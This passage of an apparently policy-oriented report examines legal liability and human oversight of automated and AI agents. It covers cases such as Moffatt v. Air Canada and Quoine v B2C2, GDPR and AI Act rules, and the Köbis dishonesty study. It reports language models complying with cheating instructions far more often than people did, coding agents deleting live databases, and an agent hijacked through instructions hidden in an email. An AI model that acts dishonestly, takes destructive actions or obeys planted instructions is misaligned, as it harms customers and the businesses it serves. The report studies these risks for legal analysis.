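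The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues for reversal on the grounds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that McGee overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, and that manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one obliges them to add more. The accelerator argument is the most serious. If McGee had taken control of the speed, he was driving the car as well as watching it, and so was more than a nominal supervisor. Before the trial, the two sides disagreed about the extent to which Autopilot was still active in the final seconds.

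Who was suing probably also mattered. Tesla won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the claim concerned a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had no part in supervising the car.

Without a supervisor to share the fault, the manufacturer would presumably bear more of it. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) predicts that the driver of a truly autonomous truck would not bear two-thirds of the blame, as McGee did, because the technology would be at fault. But a jury could also blame the company operating the truck or whoever maintained it.

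### Statements made by a chatbot

The person between an output and its effect can also be the person the output misleads, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel.

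Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused, arguing that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the information on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

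The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answer accurate, a duty it would also have for a page written by a person. No employee had approved the answer, but the tribunal did not rely on that. If an employee had glanced at the answer and missed the error, the airline would very likely still have lost.

Moffatt's own decision did not protect the airline either. The chatbot's answer had no effect until Moffatt chose to buy the tickets, and it linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had the time and authority to refuse the purchase but lacked the correct information, and the wrong information came from the airline.

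The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The reasoning would apply easily to the online shop. If the shop's agent promises a customer a refund by email, the shop can't escape responsibility by pointing out that nobody read the email first.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

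American law explicitly allows contracts to be formed without a human checkpoint. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Minnesota's version, in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

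Under a similar federal rule in the U.S. Code, an electronic agent's involvement in forming a contract does not by itself make the contract invalid, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. If the shop's agent orders 500 boxes by email and the supplier's agent accepts, the shop probably owes the money even though nobody at either company read the emails. The shop could still argue that the order was not attributable to it if an outsider had hijacked its agent with instructions hidden in an email.

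Under the model law, a confirmation step does matter in one situation. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 50 lamps instead of 5, can undo the result if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly and must not have benefited from what she received. A company is therefore in a stronger position if its software displays "Confirm 50 lamps for $2,000?" before taking the order.

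The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with a much more expensive mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed very little human attention. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

1. Quoine changed some passwords and overlooked a related update to its own trading program, which supplied most of the orders on the exchange. The program could no longer read prices from elsewhere, and the supply of orders dried up.
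2. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who were trading with borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it. Without contacting them, it began buying Ether for them at the best price available.
3. The best price available came from B2C2's software, which was asking for about 10 Bitcoin for each unit of Ether. The market rate was around 0.04.

B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for Ether worth roughly 12. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether for when the software found too few orders on the exchange. Quoine noticed the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

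Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 must have recognised. The majority disagreed and held Quoine in breach of contract. The two companies' programs always gave the same output for the same input, so the court considered what the programmers had known. It asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had set it to take advantage of them, and the majority found that he had not.

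The majority also refused to imagine what the traders would have said if they had met face to face. The traders had chosen to trade in a way that kept them from knowing the terms in advance, and had not bargained for a right to review the results. A company that wants a human checkpoint on its contracts therefore has to build or negotiate one beforehand, because a court following this decision won't add one later.

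However, monitoring can change the outcome, because the court would also consider anything a programmer or operator learned between writing the program and making the contract. If someone at B2C2 had noticed that the exchange was failing and left the software running to profit from it, Quoine's argument would have been much stronger. Refusing to look would not have helped B2C2, since the court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge.

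It is unclear how far this approach extends to language models, which can produce terms that no programmer chose and can give different answers to the same request. A court might examine what the developer knew, or what the business that wrote the agent's instructions knew, or it might drop the approach altogether. Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, already thought the approach was wrong for simple programs. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices.

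### Decisions about people

Whether a human checkpoint existed matters more directly under European data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a mortgage would qualify, but refusing a $20 refund almost certainly would not. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation, though under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. That review may come too late to prevent the decision's effect, but it can still reverse it.

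EU data protection authorities say in their guidance that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. Without this requirement, the word "solely" would seem to invite organisations to add a person who just clicks "confirm". The requirement is close to the authority and information parts of the checkpoint test.

In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, but it withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

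The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If the score did not count as a decision, the agency would have had no duty to explain it to applicants, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

A loan officer who sees the application, has time to read it and can overrule the score is a human checkpoint under the four-part test, even if she never overrules it. Under SCHUFA, the score can still be an automated decision despite her presence. The court looked at how much difference people made in practice, which is closer to the causal measure of Triantafyllou and colleagues than to a count of checkpoints.

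Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no required rate of disagreement, so courts and the regulator will have to work out what "meaningful" means. It also lets organisations make more decisions automatically than before, if people can object and obtain human intervention.

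### The two-person rule in the AI Act

Of the rules discussed here, only Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a particular number of people. It covers systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

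On its face, this requires two checks with some independence between them. The Sydney hospital's policy had similar requirements, and its nurses rarely met them. The requirement to check "separately" could also go unmet if the second officer sees the first one's answer. The rule also has a wide exception, since EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, and police forces are among the most likely users of such systems.

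The rest of Article 14 concerns the quality of oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. As in the rules for trading firms, nobody has to approve each action, so monitoring may be enough and a system can comply with a checkpoint count of zero.

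These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote identification and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

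Most agents may never come under Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the rules they trigger. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. One that answers customers and pays refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Coding agents, which have deleted live databases, are not on the high-risk list either. The Act classifies systems by their intended use, so giving a coding tool a powerful credential does not change its classification.

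Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper mismatch. They think the Act treats an AI system as a fixed object that affects the world through a human user, and that agents break this assumption. Nannini and colleagues are more willing to work within the Act. They advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, connected systems and affected people, which is much the same information that a checkpoint count requires.

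### Defective software

The AI Act is enforceable mainly through fines. An injured person who wants compensation in the EU can instead use the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive states that software is a product, so an agent can be legally defective. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

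The number of people between the product and the victim makes little difference to what the victim receives. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because other people's acts or omissions also contributed to the damage. If that rule had governed the Benavides case and the victims had proved the same defects, Tesla would have owed them the whole $129 million in compensation instead of a third of it, and could then have tried to recover part of the money from McGee.

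A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the damage. A user who approves a command that deletes her family photographs might therefore recover less than a relative whose photographs were on the same computer, because only the user had a chance to refuse the command.

A court must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so it may reject a manufacturer's assumption that users will read every prompt. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once Article 14 applies, a high-risk system that its overseer had no way to stop could fall under this presumption.

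The directive would not have covered most of the incidents in this report, even if they had happened in the EU. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they do not use professionally. PocketOS's bookings were business data, and Citigroup's $48 million was a purely financial loss. Free and open-source software is also exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Businesses that lose money through an agent must rely mainly on their contracts, which often limit the supplier's liability.

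### Blaming the nominal reviewer

Requiring human oversight can shift blame onto a person who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses the phrase "liability sponge" to describe a similar worry about human oversight under EU law.

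A shop clerk who has to clear 400 refunds in half an hour has four and a half seconds to decide each one. When one goes wrong, the log shows her name, the time and the word "approved", but not how little time she had. Employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, so the shop would usually have to pay for her negligence, but she could still lose her job. The shop could also tell customers that a person had reviewed every refund.

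McGee's case fits the idea only in part. Tesla stated in a 2016 promotional video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", which describes a nominal supervisor. But McGee had real control and misused it. He was driving at 62 mph where the limit was 45, on a road for which Autopilot was not intended, and had ignored repeated warnings. Tesla asked the jury to put all of the blame on him, and the jury refused.

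There is still good reason to keep a named person responsible. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, and each can blame the others. Air Canada blamed its chatbot. If nobody is responsible for an agent's actions, an injured customer may have no one to complain to, and nobody inside the company has much reason to fix the fault.

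It is hard to choose which person to hold responsible. Naming the clerk puts responsibility on someone who can't change how many refunds she receives or what the screen shows her. The manager who decided she should review 400 refunds in half an hour could have hired a second clerk or set a lower limit on what the agent may pay. Making the manager answerable keeps a human responsible without blaming the clerk for errors she had no real chance to catch. She would still answer for approving a refund that she had the time and information to recognise as wrong.

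Experiments on cheating give another reason to be wary of removing people from the chain. Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and instructed it in different ways.

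About 95% of people were honest when they did the reporting themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as what to report after rolling a three, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were. A vague goal let people benefit from a lie without telling it themselves or writing a rule that spelled it out.

The researchers also gave dishonest instructions to human and machine agents. People followed instructions to cheat fully in only about 25% to 40% of cases, even though they would have earned more by complying. The language models followed them in about 60% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat in that specific task reduced cheating more than general appeals to honesty did.

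Human go-betweens therefore acted as an unplanned checkpoint here when they refused to take part. An office that replaces a bookkeeper with an AI agent may lose that chance of refusal, even if the bookkeeper never had formal power to approve anything. The size of the effect in real companies is uncertain, though, because the stakes were small, nobody risked a lawsuit or their job by cheating, and the models have since changed.

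The results matter for liability because most of the rules above depend on what someone knew or intended. If an owner tells her agent to "keep refunds as low as possible" and it rejects valid claims, she can truthfully say that she never told it to cheat anyone. There may also be no clerk who remembers being told to reject valid claims. Under the approach in *Quoine*, a court would have to ask whether she knew what that instruction was likely to produce.
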